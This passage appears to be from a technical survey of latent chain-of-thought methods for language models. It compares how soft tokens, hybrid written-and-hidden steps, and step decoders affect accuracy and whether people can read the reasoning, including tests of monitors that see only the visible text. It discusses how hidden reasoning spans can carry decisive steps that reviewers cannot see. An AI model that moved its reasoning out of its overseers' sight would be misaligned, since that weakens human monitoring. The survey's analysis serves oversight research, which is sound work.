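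These designs are more alike than they look from their formulas. Liu and colleagues prove that, under squared error, the best guess at the next token's embedding is the probability-weighted average of all the embeddings. By the same result, a layer $g$ that started from a real token and minimized the path loss exactly would move to the average of the possible next embeddings, which is a soft token.

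### Accuracy with and without the constraint

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the accuracy when the latent thoughts are raw hidden states instead. The designs use different training data and test sets, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Design | Model and test | Explicit chain of thought | With the constraint | Raw hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Thoughts Tuning | Llama 3B, four arithmetic sets | 50.5 | 52.4 | 44.4 |
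| Latent Thoughts Tuning | Llama 8B, four arithmetic sets | 61.7 | 68.8 | 45.3 |
| Latent-SFT | Llama 1B, four arithmetic sets | 53.8 | 55.8 | 47.7 |
| Latent-SFT | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 67.8 |
| Latent-SFT | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 7.8 |
| Geometric Latent Reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K within 1,024 steps | 38.9 | 47.8 | 5.7 |

The best evidence that the mismatch does harm comes from the 8B model. It scored 61.6% when Liu and colleagues trained it with blank placeholders that carry no thought, but 45.3% with raw hidden states. It is less clear that the hidden state should have a 0.6 weight in the blend. Soft Thinking, which leaves the hidden state out, averaged 66.0% on the same model, less than three points behind the blend. An appendix to the paper describes the raw-hidden-state ablation as removing the hidden state, which contradicts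 the main text and the results table.

Latent-SFT has the cleanest ablation, because it changes only the form of the latent thought. Its lead over written reasoning is weaker evidence. Deng and colleagues capped every chain at about 4,000 tokens, and the written chains on AIME averaged 4,016, so most of them must have reached the cap. They also report that the 1B model's chains were 5.5 times shorter than written ones, though using one thought for every two tokens should only halve the length. The length does roughly halve in their worked example, so the written chains behind the 5.5 figure were presumably wordier.

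For Geometric Latent Reasoning, the last column comes from a separately trained Coconut-style model, so the comparison changes more than the path loss. Kumar and colleagues' closer tests altered the moves at run time, on 300 problems with Qwen3-1.7B:

| Moves during ten latent steps | Accuracy | Median steps, latent and written |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 72.3% | 183.5 |
| None (the same input repeated) | 76.0% | 948 |
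| Random direction, same size | 53.0% | 315.5 |
| Learned direction plus noise, same size | 58.7% | 233 |

The learned moves therefore save steps but don't improve accuracy. The difference in accuracy with and without them is within the margin of error, and explicit chain of thought is often more accurate once it has 2,048 or 4,096 steps.

*A\*-Thought-V2* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is evidence that larger models can take raw hidden states as inputs. In training, each latent thought is a plain average of the token embeddings in a step and has to predict that step's tokens. At run time, the model feeds back its raw hidden states instead. Qwen3.6-27B still averaged 93.9% on six benchmarks with this method, against 92.9% after training on the written solutions. Raw hidden states may be tolerable when the loss ties them to words and written text comes before and after them.

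### What closeness guarantees

Requiring a latent thought to be a linear combination of token embeddings may not, on its own, restrict it at all. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and 1,536 numbers in each embedding. Writing a vector as a linear combination of these embeddings means finding about 150,000 weights that satisfy 1,536 equations. If the embeddings span the space, there are infinitely many solutions for every vector, including one of pure noise.

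Deng and colleagues' formal definition of a latent thought allows any real weights on the token embeddings, so it doesn't keep the thought close to them. They argue that the embeddings mostly vary along a small number of directions. That is true of the matrices they measured, but large weights can still move a thought far along the directions with little variation. The restriction comes from the softmax in their method, which makes the weights non-negative and sum to one.

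Both conditions are necessary, as a vocabulary of four tokens in two dimensions shows:

| Token | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "add" | (1, 0) |
| "subtract" | (−1, 0) |
| "first" | (0, 1) |
| "last" | (0, −1) |

If the weights only have to sum to one, they can produce any point in the plane. For example, weights of 1 on "add", −2 on "subtract" and 2 on "first" give the vector (3, 2). *RuPLaR* (2026) defines its soft tokens this way, with real weights that sum to one, but calls them convex combinations, which also require non-negative weights. That requirement limits the vectors to the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the diamond with the four tokens at its corners, and (3, 2) is well outside it.

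Even inside the hull, a vector can have more than one reading. The origin can be read as half "add" and half "subtract", as half "first" and half "last", or as a quarter of each of the four. Allowing only two non-zero weights rules out the last reading but not the first two.

In a real model, two different mixtures of ten token embeddings should rarely produce exactly the same vector. They can do so only if the embeddings involved, at most twenty, are linearly dependent, and 1,536 dimensions leave plenty of room for them to be independent. But Latent-SFT's softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some weight, so there are always other sets of weights that produce the same vector. Averaging also loses token order. In *A\*-Thought-V2*, the steps "5 − 3" and "3 − 5" would have the same training vector if they split into the same tokens.

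If half "add" and half "subtract" gives the same vector as half "first" and half "last", then in the same context both lead to exactly the same computation from that input onward. So we can't tell, even from an exact log of the mixture weights, whether the model treated the vector as the logged mixture.

Latent Thoughts Tuning gives a weaker guarantee, because its blend usually lies outside the hull. Liu and colleagues prove that the blend is at most $\alpha$ times as far from the hull as the hidden state was. This holds because mixing the hull point nearest the hidden state with $e_{\text{pred}}$ in the same proportions gives a point in the hull whose distance from the blend is exactly $\alpha$ times the original distance. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, up to 60% of the distance remains. A builder can log the word weights behind $e_{\text{pred}}$, but the rest of the vector has no such breakdown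 into words, and the reasoning could be there.

Koriagin and colleagues show that a proper mixture, with non-negative weights that sum to one, can also be unreadable. Their weights apply to 12,288 learned vectors instead of the vocabulary. These vectors start as copies of common token embeddings, but reinforcement learning changes them, so a large weight on one of them no longer corresponds to a word. Their 1.5B model did worse than SofT-GRPO, which keeps the real embeddings, on a single attempt (57.3% against 61.4%) and slightly better on Pass@32 (86.2% against 85.2%).

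### What a person can read

The stated reasons for staying near the token embeddings in all three designs are stability and accuracy. Latent-SFT also aims to preserve the meaning of the intermediate steps, but only the model has to recover that meaning. None of the papers tests whether a person can follow the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues call their latent steps "non-verbalizable" and report no attempt to decode them. They suggest that the placeholders are still useful for interpretation, since each one marks a place where the model was uncertain. The solutions in their examples are almost fully written out, but a reader can't see what the model computed at the placeholders.

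Deng and colleagues offer the most evidence, and it is mixed. They count how many tokens of the reference solution appear among the $K$ most probable tokens at the matching latent step. The average is above one for almost every GSM8K-Aug problem, so the thoughts do contain words from the solution. But $K$ goes up to 300, and short equations use few distinct digits and operators, which might rank that high anyway. Counting matches with the solution to a different problem would be a useful control.

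Their worked example is less encouraging. A duck owner collects 16 eggs, uses 3 and 4 of them, and sells the rest at $2 each, so the solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The model's answer was correct, but the most probable tokens of its latent thoughts, joined together, begin "47 <<000=>>9218". The 16 and the 3 are missing, though someone who already knows the solution may spot 9, 2 and 18 at the end. Deng and colleagues describe these tokens as unintelligible to humans.

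They also claim that the thoughts hold three or four solutions at once. To test this, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions, scored how much probability the latent steps gave to each one's tokens, and converted the scores into shares. The test is flawed because the shares are relative. If the latent steps gave no probability to any of the solutions, all would get equal shares, and the measured parallelism would be at its maximum. The claim also fits poorly with Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models made almost no use of their latent thoughts on a graph puzzle.

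Kumar and colleagues found that latent thoughts were far from the written path. They matched each latent step to the most similar point in a written solution and compared the input vectors. At the last step, the cosine distance was about 0.985, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Distance from the path was about the same for right and wrong answers. The ten tokens nearest to a latent thought included one from the next stretch of the written solution less than 0.3% of the time, so listing the nearest tokens fails as a readout. These results don't prove that the thoughts left the hull of the token embeddings, because a broad mixture can be far from every single token and still lie inside it.

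Kumar and colleagues didn't intend the thoughts to be readable. In early experiments, training the latent positions to predict words made the model worse, and they think this was because the training pulled each thought back toward a single token. Latent-SFT also trains its thoughts to predict words and gains accuracy, but its targets are spread over many tokens.

In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a bus carries 84 passengers, with men and women in a ratio of 5 to 9, and 20 women get off. After 20 latent steps, the model's text starts with 54 − 20 = 34, which is correct, but never shows how the model got 54.

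## Writing some steps as text and leaving others latent

In the bus example, a reader could check the subtraction but not the 54. Several designs split the reasoning like this on purpose, writing part of it in ordinary tokens and leaving the rest latent. The written part needs no decoding, but a reviewer has to know who or what decides which part gets written, and whether the hidden part keeps influencing the model.

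### Replacing the start of the chain with codes

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, replace the first part of a written solution with codes. They begin by training a VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder), which consists of an encoder, a decoder and a codebook of 1,024 vectors. The encoder turns each chunk of 16 text tokens into one vector $\bar{x}$. The nearest codebook vector, $q(\bar{x})$, then takes its place, and the decoder tries to rebuild the text $X$ from the codebook vectors and a summary of the prompt. The loss has three terms:

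$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p\big(X \mid q(\bar{x}), \text{prompt}\big) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[\bar{x}] - q(\bar{x}) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert \bar{x} - \mathrm{sg}[q(\bar{x})] \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second moves the codebook vectors toward the encoder's output, and the third keeps the encoder's output near those vectors.

Each codebook vector becomes a new token in the language model's vocabulary. Su and colleagues then fine-tune the model on solutions in which codes replace the first $m$ tokens and the rest remains text. They choose $m$ at random for each example, up to 256, so that the model trains on many different mixtures of codes and text. Because the codes come first in the training data, the hidden part comes first in the model's output too, but the model's own predictions determine when it returns to text at run time. A reader sees a few code numbers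 followed by the later part of the solution.

Su and colleagues tried other replacement schemes on Llama models. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks. I recalculated the averages from the individual scores because some of the printed averages don't match those scores.

| What the codes replace | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully written solution) | 13.6 | 25.8 | 33.4 |
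| The start, up to a random point | 17.4 | 28.7 | 37.9 |
| Each chunk with probability one half | 16.5 | 23.4 | 36.4 |
| Everything, in gradual stages | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Everything at once | 5.6 | 11.8 | 15.1 |
| No reasoning at all, only an answer | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 |

Replacing all the reasoning text with codes lost most of the benefit of reasoning. Su and colleagues attribute this to the codes being new to the model, which the remaining text helps it interpret. The size of the codebook may also matter. A choice among 1,024 codes carries ten bits, about enough to specify one three-digit number, so a chunk with several numbers may not fit. Any remaining text can restate the numbers that the codes lost.

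Where the codes go seems to matter less than how much of the reasoning they replace. With the 8B model, replacing the start beat replacing random chunks by 1.5 points, but this lead comes from a single benchmark of 30 questions, on which the model got 9 right instead of 5. Replacing random chunks did better on four of the other six benchmarks. But with the 3B model, replacing the start did better on all seven.

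Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns and answer that their decoder can turn the codes into readable text. The ten-bit limit weakens this answer because the decoder has to fill in whatever the code leaves out, with help from the prompt, and could write a plausible step with the wrong number. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and response length but not the quality of the decoded text. Most of the reasoning stays written anyway, since the codes shorten responses by only 17% on average.

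Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, use the same order, with latent exploration first and explicit verification afterward.

### Hiding every other step

*SpiralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2025) alternates between latent and written steps. A four-step solution becomes two training examples, one with steps 1 and 3 latent and the other with steps 2 and 4 latent. At run time, the program inserts the first latent block, and the model has learned to insert another after each written step, so the reader normally sees the even-numbered steps. The alternation does not depend on what a step contains, and Piao and Park suggest that future models could decide when to reason latently.

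Each latent step is a block of five or six latent thoughts, which the model refines over several rounds (five for arithmetic problems). After each round, a small network converts the hidden states at those positions into vectors about as large as typical token embeddings, and these become the inputs for the next round.

The loss also pulls each latent step toward the written step it replaces. A frozen copy of the model, trained on fully written solutions, supplies its hidden state $h_{\text{text}}$ at the marker that ends the written step. The hidden state $h_{\text{latent}}$ at the end of the latent block has to match it at each of the $L$ layers:

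$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert h^{l}_{\text{latent}} - h^{l}_{\text{text}} \rVert_1}{\sigma^{l}}$$

Here $\sigma^l$ is the typical spread of the hidden states at layer $l$. The loss gives later rounds more weight. CODI uses a similar loss, but only at one token just before the answer, while SpiralThinker has a target for every latent step.

The refinement only helps in combination with this loss. On GSM8K-Aug, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored as follows:

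| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the alignment loss | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| With the alignment loss | 48.7% | 56.6% |

The same model scored 62.0% with fully written solutions.

Piao and Park also looked up the token embeddings nearest to the latent thoughts for one test problem. They found a multiplication sign and intermediate results that moved toward the correct values over the rounds. This single example suggests that latent thoughts may be partly readable, at least in arithmetic.

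### Deciding token by token

*ThinkRouter* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) chooses between ordinary and soft tokens based on the model's confidence, and it needs no training. If the most probable next token has a probability below a threshold $\tau$, the program samples an ordinary token. Otherwise it feeds back a soft token. In the earlier multiplication example, "4" had a probability of 0.7, so the program would sample an ordinary token with $\tau$ at 0.8 and feed back a soft token with $\tau$ at 0.6.

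The program records the sampled token at ordinary steps and the most probable token at soft steps, so the readable chain has no gaps. This chain is also closer to the model's input than Soft Thinking's readout, because ThinkRouter uses ordinary tokens at the steps where a top-1 readout would omit the most weight. At the remaining steps, the readout omits at most $1-\tau$ of the weight. Xu and colleagues found that the ordinary tokens were often words such as "but", "alternatively" and "verify", which appear where a solution may change direction.

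With Qwen3-8B, ThinkRouter averaged 80.5% on two years of AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 69.1% for ordinary sampling and 74.3% for Soft Thinking. But choosing at random between soft and ordinary tokens reached 76.4%, so switching at all accounted for much of the gain. The AIME scores also cover only 20 problems per year, because Xu and colleagues set aside the other ten to choose the threshold. On two programming benchmarks, ThinkRouter beat random switching by 0.7 points.

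In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) choose which tokens to keep as text by how much information they carry, rather than by confidence, which measures how hard a token is to predict. Their method, VITAL, scores every token in a written solution with an existing text-compression tool. Within each step, it keeps the top 20% and replaces each run of other tokens with one latent placeholder. A small network called a gate learns this pattern and, at run time, decides at each position whether the model writes a token or feeds back its hidden state, as in Coconut.

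To check whether the choice of tokens matters, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with different selections and averaged its accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems:

| Tokens that stay written | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 71.3% |
| Most important 20% | 65.4% |
| Random 20% | 64.1% |
| Least important 20% | 62.1% |
| None (Coconut) | 62.0% |

Writing the least important tokens was no better than writing nothing. Writing important tokens and writing random ones gave similar scores, and each score comes from a single training run, so I am not sure which of those two is better.

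The text VITAL writes is not very readable. It has a larger share of numbers and fewer connecting words than an ordinary chain of thought. The compression tool rates tokens by how much they help preserve a text, not by how much they would help a reviewer find an error. Zhou and colleagues warn that showing only a few tokens may make the model's behavior less transparent.

*HybridCoT* similarly keeps critical text, such as mathematical operations, and compresses the rest of the reasoning into latent thoughts. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model writes each block of text in full before compressing it, and a language model's annotations determine which mathematical spans stay in the context. The compression shortens the context but doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model generates.

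*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes HybridCoT's interpretability as partial, which is true of the text that remains in the context. But if the model writes every block in full, a developer could save the blocks before compression and show them all to a reader. The saved text still wouldn't show which parts of it survived compression, and later steps work from the compressed version.

### Unpacking latent steps into the context

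Zhu and Sui (2026), in *CoLT*, avoid this problem by putting text back where the latent step was. They call each latent step a tool call. Instead of writing an equation, the main model produces one or more seed tokens, and their last-layer hidden states $\mathbf{H}$ hold the content of the step. A linear layer $P_D$ converts these states into inputs for a small decoder, which writes out the step's tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$:

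$$p(R \mid \mathbf{Z}) = \prod_k p(r_k \mid \mathbf{Z}, r_{<k}), \qquad \mathbf{Z} = P_D(\mathbf{H})$$

The written step then replaces the seed tokens in the context, and the main model continues from the text alone. In training, the main model learns when to produce seed tokens, and the decoder learns to reproduce the correct step. Backpropagating the decoder's error into the main model also trains it what to store in the hidden states. In the main experiments, the decoder has a single layer and each step uses one seed token, so the main model does less computation than if it wrote every token itself.

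A four-step problem shows how this differs from alternate-step hiding. A shop buys 6 boxes of 12 mugs for $150 in total. Seven mugs arrive broken, and the shop sells the rest for $4 each. What is its profit?

| Step | Alternate-step hiding | Unpacking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 12 = 72 | **Hidden**, latent block stays in context | **Visible**, text replaces the seed token |
| 72 − 7 = 65 | **Visible**, written by the model | **Visible**, text replaces the seed token |
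| 65 × 4 = 260 | **Hidden**, latent block stays in context | **Visible**, text replaces the seed token |
| 260 − 150 = 110 | **Visible**, written by the model | **Visible**, text replaces the seed token |

Suppose the model fails to account for the broken mugs at the third step and calculates 72 × 4 = 288. With alternate-step hiding, the reader sees 72 − 7 = 65 and then 288 − 150 = 138. A careful reader will notice that no visible step produces 288 and may work out where it came from. With unpacking, the reader sees the mistaken calculation itself.

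Suppose the hidden state correctly holds 260, but the decoder writes 65 × 4 = 270. CoLT's main model receives 270 and will probably answer 120. That answer is wrong because of the decoder's error, but the reader still sees the number the model used. If the latent block had stayed in the context and the decoder had only produced a readout for people, the reader would have seen 270 while the model used 260.

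The unpacked text is therefore a complete record of what passes from one step to the next, as long as the software removes the seed tokens and their stored attention keys and values. Otherwise, later positions could still draw on the hidden content. But as with an ordinary chain of thought, this doesn't prove that the model used the text.

CoLT is fairly accurate on short equations. With it, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 45.3% of GSM8K-Aug problems, compared with 49.4% when it wrote out full solutions. Reinforcement learning raised CoLT's score to 48.9%. CoLT did much worse on MATH, where the solutions don't come divided into equations. Zhu and Sui treated every four tokens as a step, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 6.5%, compared with 23.5% using an ordinary chain of thought. They suspect that the arbitrary divisions are to blame. Using CoLT on ordinary prose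 would require a better way to divide it into steps.

### When the deciding step stays hidden

The mug problem makes hidden steps look less harmful than they are. Each visible equation begins with the result of the hidden one before it, so a reader can fill in the gaps. When the reasoning is in words, a visible step often doesn't include the result of the hidden step before it.

Piao and Park asked SpiralThinker whether amoebas can get cancer. After a latent step, it wrote: "Cancer is a disease that arises from abnormal cell growth and division." After another latent step, it concluded that amoebas cannot get cancer. The two sentences read smoothly together, but the first doesn't support the second. The reason given in the reference solution, that amoebas have only one cell, never appears in the visible text. A reader can't tell whether the model used that fact or guessed, and guessing is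 plausible because the model got only 63.3% of these yes-or-no questions right. When asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the model explained which states the West Coast includes and answered no, without writing where Miami is.

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* by Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing this failure directly. Its agents, built on Qwen3 models, write a marker to enter latent mode and return to text when a latent thought is closest to the embedding of the closing marker. In the training data, language models' judgments and the agent's own uncertainty determined which steps became latent, and a small set of key steps stayed in text for tool use and auditing.

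Zou and colleagues hid the latent spans and gave other models only the visible text from 560 mathematics problems. They compared the results with those for agents of the same size that write everything:

| Test | Hybrid, 8B | Text only, 8B | Hybrid, 14B | Text only, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitor predicts whether the answer is right (AUROC) | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| Strong monitor predicts the same | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
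| Judge finds the first visible error | 99.2% | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Visible text helps a weak reader guess the agent's answer | +0.25 | +0.17 | +0.30 | +0.28 |

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of right and wrong answers. By these measures, the partial text was about as useful as a complete chain, and sometimes more useful.

The tests are inconclusive, however. The strong monitor may be able to solve many of the problems itself. The error test requires finding the first wrong step in the visible text, so a mistake that begins in a latent span still counts as found if a later written step repeats it. In mathematics, visible steps also tend to contain traces of the hidden ones, as in the mugs example.

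The agent also relied heavily on the hidden spans. On MATH-500, the 14B agent's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 48.6% when Zou and colleagues replaced its latent thoughts with those from another problem. Replacing each latent thought with the nearest token embedding lowered accuracy only to 87.2%. For this design, a list of the nearest tokens would preserve most of what the agent needs to reach its answers, so a builder has little reason to hide those spans from reviewers.

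No published test seems to check whether someone reading only the visible text would notice a wrong step planted in a latent segment. A builder could adapt Zou and colleagues' replacement experiment to do this by altering one latent span, keeping the cases in which a correct answer becomes wrong, and counting how often the visible text reveals the reason. The test should include questions like the one about amoebas, where a reader can't work out the missing fact from the surrounding sentences.

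## Training latent states to predict the written steps

SpiralThinker trains each latent step to match a hidden state that the model computes while reading the written step. Other designs use the step's words as the target, which a decoder or the model's own output head has to produce from the latent thoughts during training. This loss rewards readability directly, whereas readability is a by-product in Coconut and CODI. Accuracy usually improves too, because latent thoughts without their own targets can end up containing very little information.

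### How latent thoughts collapse without step targets

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, tested whether giving Coconut more latent thoughts would make it more accurate. They used GPT-2 and GSM8K-Aug, with two vectors for each reasoning step. Accuracy generally rose as they went from one step to four. At five steps (ten vectors), training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, below the 19.1% GPT-2 gets when it answers without reasoning.

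Wei and colleagues measured how far apart the latent thoughts were, and how far they were from the center of the token embeddings:

| Model with five latent steps | Distance between latent thoughts | Distance to the center of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training run | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Collapsed run | 4.2 | 39.4 |
| With SIM-CoT's step targets | 32.8 | 29.8 |

In the collapsed run, the latent thoughts had become nearly identical and drifted away from the embeddings. Projecting them onto the vocabulary returned mostly numbers and almost no operators, so a reader couldn't tell from those results alone whether the model was adding or subtracting.

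In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each vector. They gave GPT-2 six latent steps and computed the loss only on the answer. Most of the gradient reached the first step, and little reached the other five. The model can reduce its loss by relying on the early positions, and nothing keeps the later ones close to a useful representation.

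Coconut's curriculum helps, because at each stage the latent thoughts have to support the written steps that remain. Chen and colleagues combined it with two kinds of extra target, and also tried each target without it:

| Extra target for each latent step | Loss on the answer only | Coconut's curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 31.2% |
| The average token embedding of the written step | 13.1% | 23.2% |
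| The words of the step, through a decoder | 18.2% | 34.9% |

For comparison, GPT-2 scored 18.7% with no reasoning and 43.1% with written reasoning. The decoder helped only when combined with the curriculum. The curriculum's score dropped from 31.2% to 24.7% when the optimizer was not reset at each stage.

Average embeddings made results worse in both columns. This seems to be mostly because the model failed to produce the right averages, and only a little because averaging loses information. When Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct averages as inputs, it scored 41.2%, only two points below written reasoning.

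Other methods use embeddings as targets less rigidly. A plain average of a step's token embeddings loses their order, so *MUX* (2026) weights each embedding by its token's position in the step. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, "5 − 3" gives most weight to 5 and "3 − 5" gives most to 3, so the order can be recovered. This guarantee applies only to the target, which the model may miss at run time. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares latent thoughts and written tokens through a shared set of learned reference vectors, so the two sequences can have different lengths.

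### SIM-CoT: a decoder for each step

SIM-CoT adds an auxiliary decoder to Coconut or CODI during training. The decoder has the same architecture as the main model. It receives the latent thought $z_k$ without the question and learns to write step $k$, whose tokens are $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}, \dots$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \sum_t \log p_{\text{dec}}\big(y_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t}\big)$$

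The gradient of this loss passes through the decoder and the latent thought into the main model, which learns to store the step's content in that thought. A second loss trains the main model to give the right answer. After training, a developer can keep the decoder to read the latent thoughts, or discard it, in which case running the model takes the same compute as the underlying method.

Accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, improved for every model that Wei and colleagues tried:

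| Model | Explicit chain of thought | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama 1B | 58.4 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3B | 71.5 | not tested | not tested | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama 8B | 71.7 | not tested | not tested | 61.1 | 64.1 |

SIM-CoT gains 8 or 9 points over Coconut but at most 3.4 over CODI, which already has an extra training signal. At 8B, it still trails explicit reasoning by 7.6 points, although the abstract describes it as closing that gap on larger models.

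A decoder larger than the main model can reduce accuracy. With a 1B main model, a 1B decoder raised CODI's accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but a 3B or 8B decoder lowered it to about 50%. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger decoder has to translate the main model's representation, which a second copy of the same model already shares.

In one of their examples, a problem about 120 watermelons, the decoder turned four latent thoughts into these steps:

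- 0.3 × 120 = 36
- 120 − 36 = 84
- 3/4 × 84 = 63
- 84 − 63 = 21

This is much easier to read than a list of probable tokens, since each step is a complete equation with its operators. But the published examples are tidier than the raw output. The number of latent thoughts is fixed, so on short problems the model continues after reaching the answer, and the extra latent thoughts decode to the answer again. Wei and colleagues leave these repeats out of their figures. They also show only problems that the model solved, and they don't report how often the decoded steps are right.

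### LOTUS: one latent position for each written token

SIM-CoT produces latent thoughts one after another, and each has to hold a whole step. LOTUS, the design in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026), gives each step more space and computes all the steps together. For Llama models, it puts 150 latent positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. Each block corresponds to one step of the written solution, and each position in a block to one token.

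The model processes all 150 positions in parallel. It then adds the resulting hidden states to the learned starting vectors $E$ and runs again, for six rounds:

$$h^{(t)} = f\big(E + h^{(t-1)} \mid \text{question}\big)$$

This method applies recurrent depth to a block of latent positions. The top-layer results of one round become inputs to the next, so later steps can build on earlier ones even though the model computes all the steps at once.

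Fan and colleagues train the model with two losses. The step loss passes each final hidden state through the model's own output head and compares the prediction with the corresponding written token $T_{i,j}$, which is token $j$ of step $i$. With $N$ target tokens in total,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j \log p\big(T_{i,j} \mid h^{(6)}_{i,j}\big)$$

For the answer loss, the model takes the final hidden states as inputs at the latent positions and predicts the answer $A$:

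$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_m \log p\big(A_m \mid \text{question},\, h^{(6)},\, A_{<m}\big)$$

The total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$. As in Coconut, a curriculum replaces the written steps one at a time.

Both losses are necessary because the step loss scores each position separately. In the earlier problem, a duck owner has 16 eggs and uses 3 and then 4 of them. One solution starts with 3 + 4 = 7 and another with 16 − 3 = 13. If both are equally common in the training data, the step loss is lowest when the first position gives equal probability to 3 and 16, the second to plus and minus, and so on. Taking one token from each position could then produce "16 + 4 = 13". The step loss makes the right tokens available but doesn't penalize mismatched combinations. Fan and colleagues argue that the answer loss does, since the answer depends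 on all the positions jointly.

LOTUS stays close to explicit chain of thought on GSM8K as models grow, while SIM-CoT falls behind:

| Model | Explicit chain of thought | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | LOTUS with CODI's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 1B | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3B | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 70.6 |

At 3B, LOTUS alone is 1.5 points behind explicit reasoning, and adding CODI's loss brings it within one point. On three other arithmetic sets, LOTUS averages 63.9% against 62.1% for explicit reasoning, though explicit reasoning does better on the set with large numbers. When Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS on solutions in full sentences, with 50 positions per block, it nearly matched explicit reasoning (68.1% against 68.4%), and its reasoning phase was 6.9 times faster.

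The ablations on the 3B model show where the accuracy comes from. With no step loss, LOTUS still scored 63.3%, slightly more than SIM-CoT, so the looped architecture does much of the work. CODI's loss alone raised this to 64.4%, and the step loss raised it to 70.0%. The design also needs enough positions and enough rounds:

| Positions per block | Accuracy | | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
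| 1 | 49.7% | | 2 | 14.6% |
| 5 | 67.5% | | 4 | 52.6% |
| 10 | 68.4% | | 5 | 68.1% |
| 25 | 70.0% | | 6 | 70.0% |

With two rounds, the model did far worse than a model that answers without reasoning (38.3%). The curriculum adds rounds and blocks together, so a model with few rounds has to compute several dependent steps in each round.

### What the LOTUS readout contains

The output head learned to predict written tokens from these positions, so reading them only requires projecting them onto the vocabulary. Fan and colleagues measured how often this produced the correct token on the GSM8K test problems. They also built LOTUS-aux, which has the same looped design but trains its latent blocks through a separate decoder, as SIM-CoT does.

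| Model and reading method | Correct token ranked first | Correct token in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS, output head | 70.9% | 85.8% |
| LOTUS without the step loss, output head | 9.4% | 26.5% |
| LOTUS without the answer loss, output head | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| LOTUS-aux, decoder continuing from its own text | 64.5% | 76.7% |
| LOTUS-aux, decoder given the correct preceding tokens | 84.3% | 93.9% |

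The last row is an upper bound, because nobody has the correct preceding tokens when reading a new solution.

The step loss makes the readout legible. But the third row is strange, because that model trained only to predict these tokens and still predicted them badly. Fan and colleagues say the model lacks the coordination between blocks that the answer loss provides. That would explain tokens that don't fit together, but not such a low hit rate. Another possible cause is that they choose checkpoints by answer accuracy, which is a poor way to choose them for a model that never trained to answer.

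The 70.9% figure is also hard to interpret. It presumably includes brackets and equals signs, which are easy to predict because they occur in every step, but it also penalizes valid solutions that differ from the reference. For the duck problem, the reference starts with 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, while the first three LOTUS blocks began with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. This solution is correct and far more legible than Latent-SFT's readout for the same problem.

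After each equation, the block continues with extra tokens such as repeated brackets and stray digits. The fourth block contains the false equation 18 × 2 = 18. Neither is surprising, because the step loss excludes positions after the end of a step and blocks after the end of a solution. A readout tool could cut each block at its first closing bracket, but it would still need a way to identify the blocks to ignore.

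Fan and colleagues also looked for valid steps that the model had not seen in training. For 341 training questions, they used another model to find correct solutions absent from the training data. Of the intermediate numbers that appeared only in those solutions, 15.3% ranked first at some latent position and 64.0% ranked in the top five. Random numbers from other questions were much less probable.

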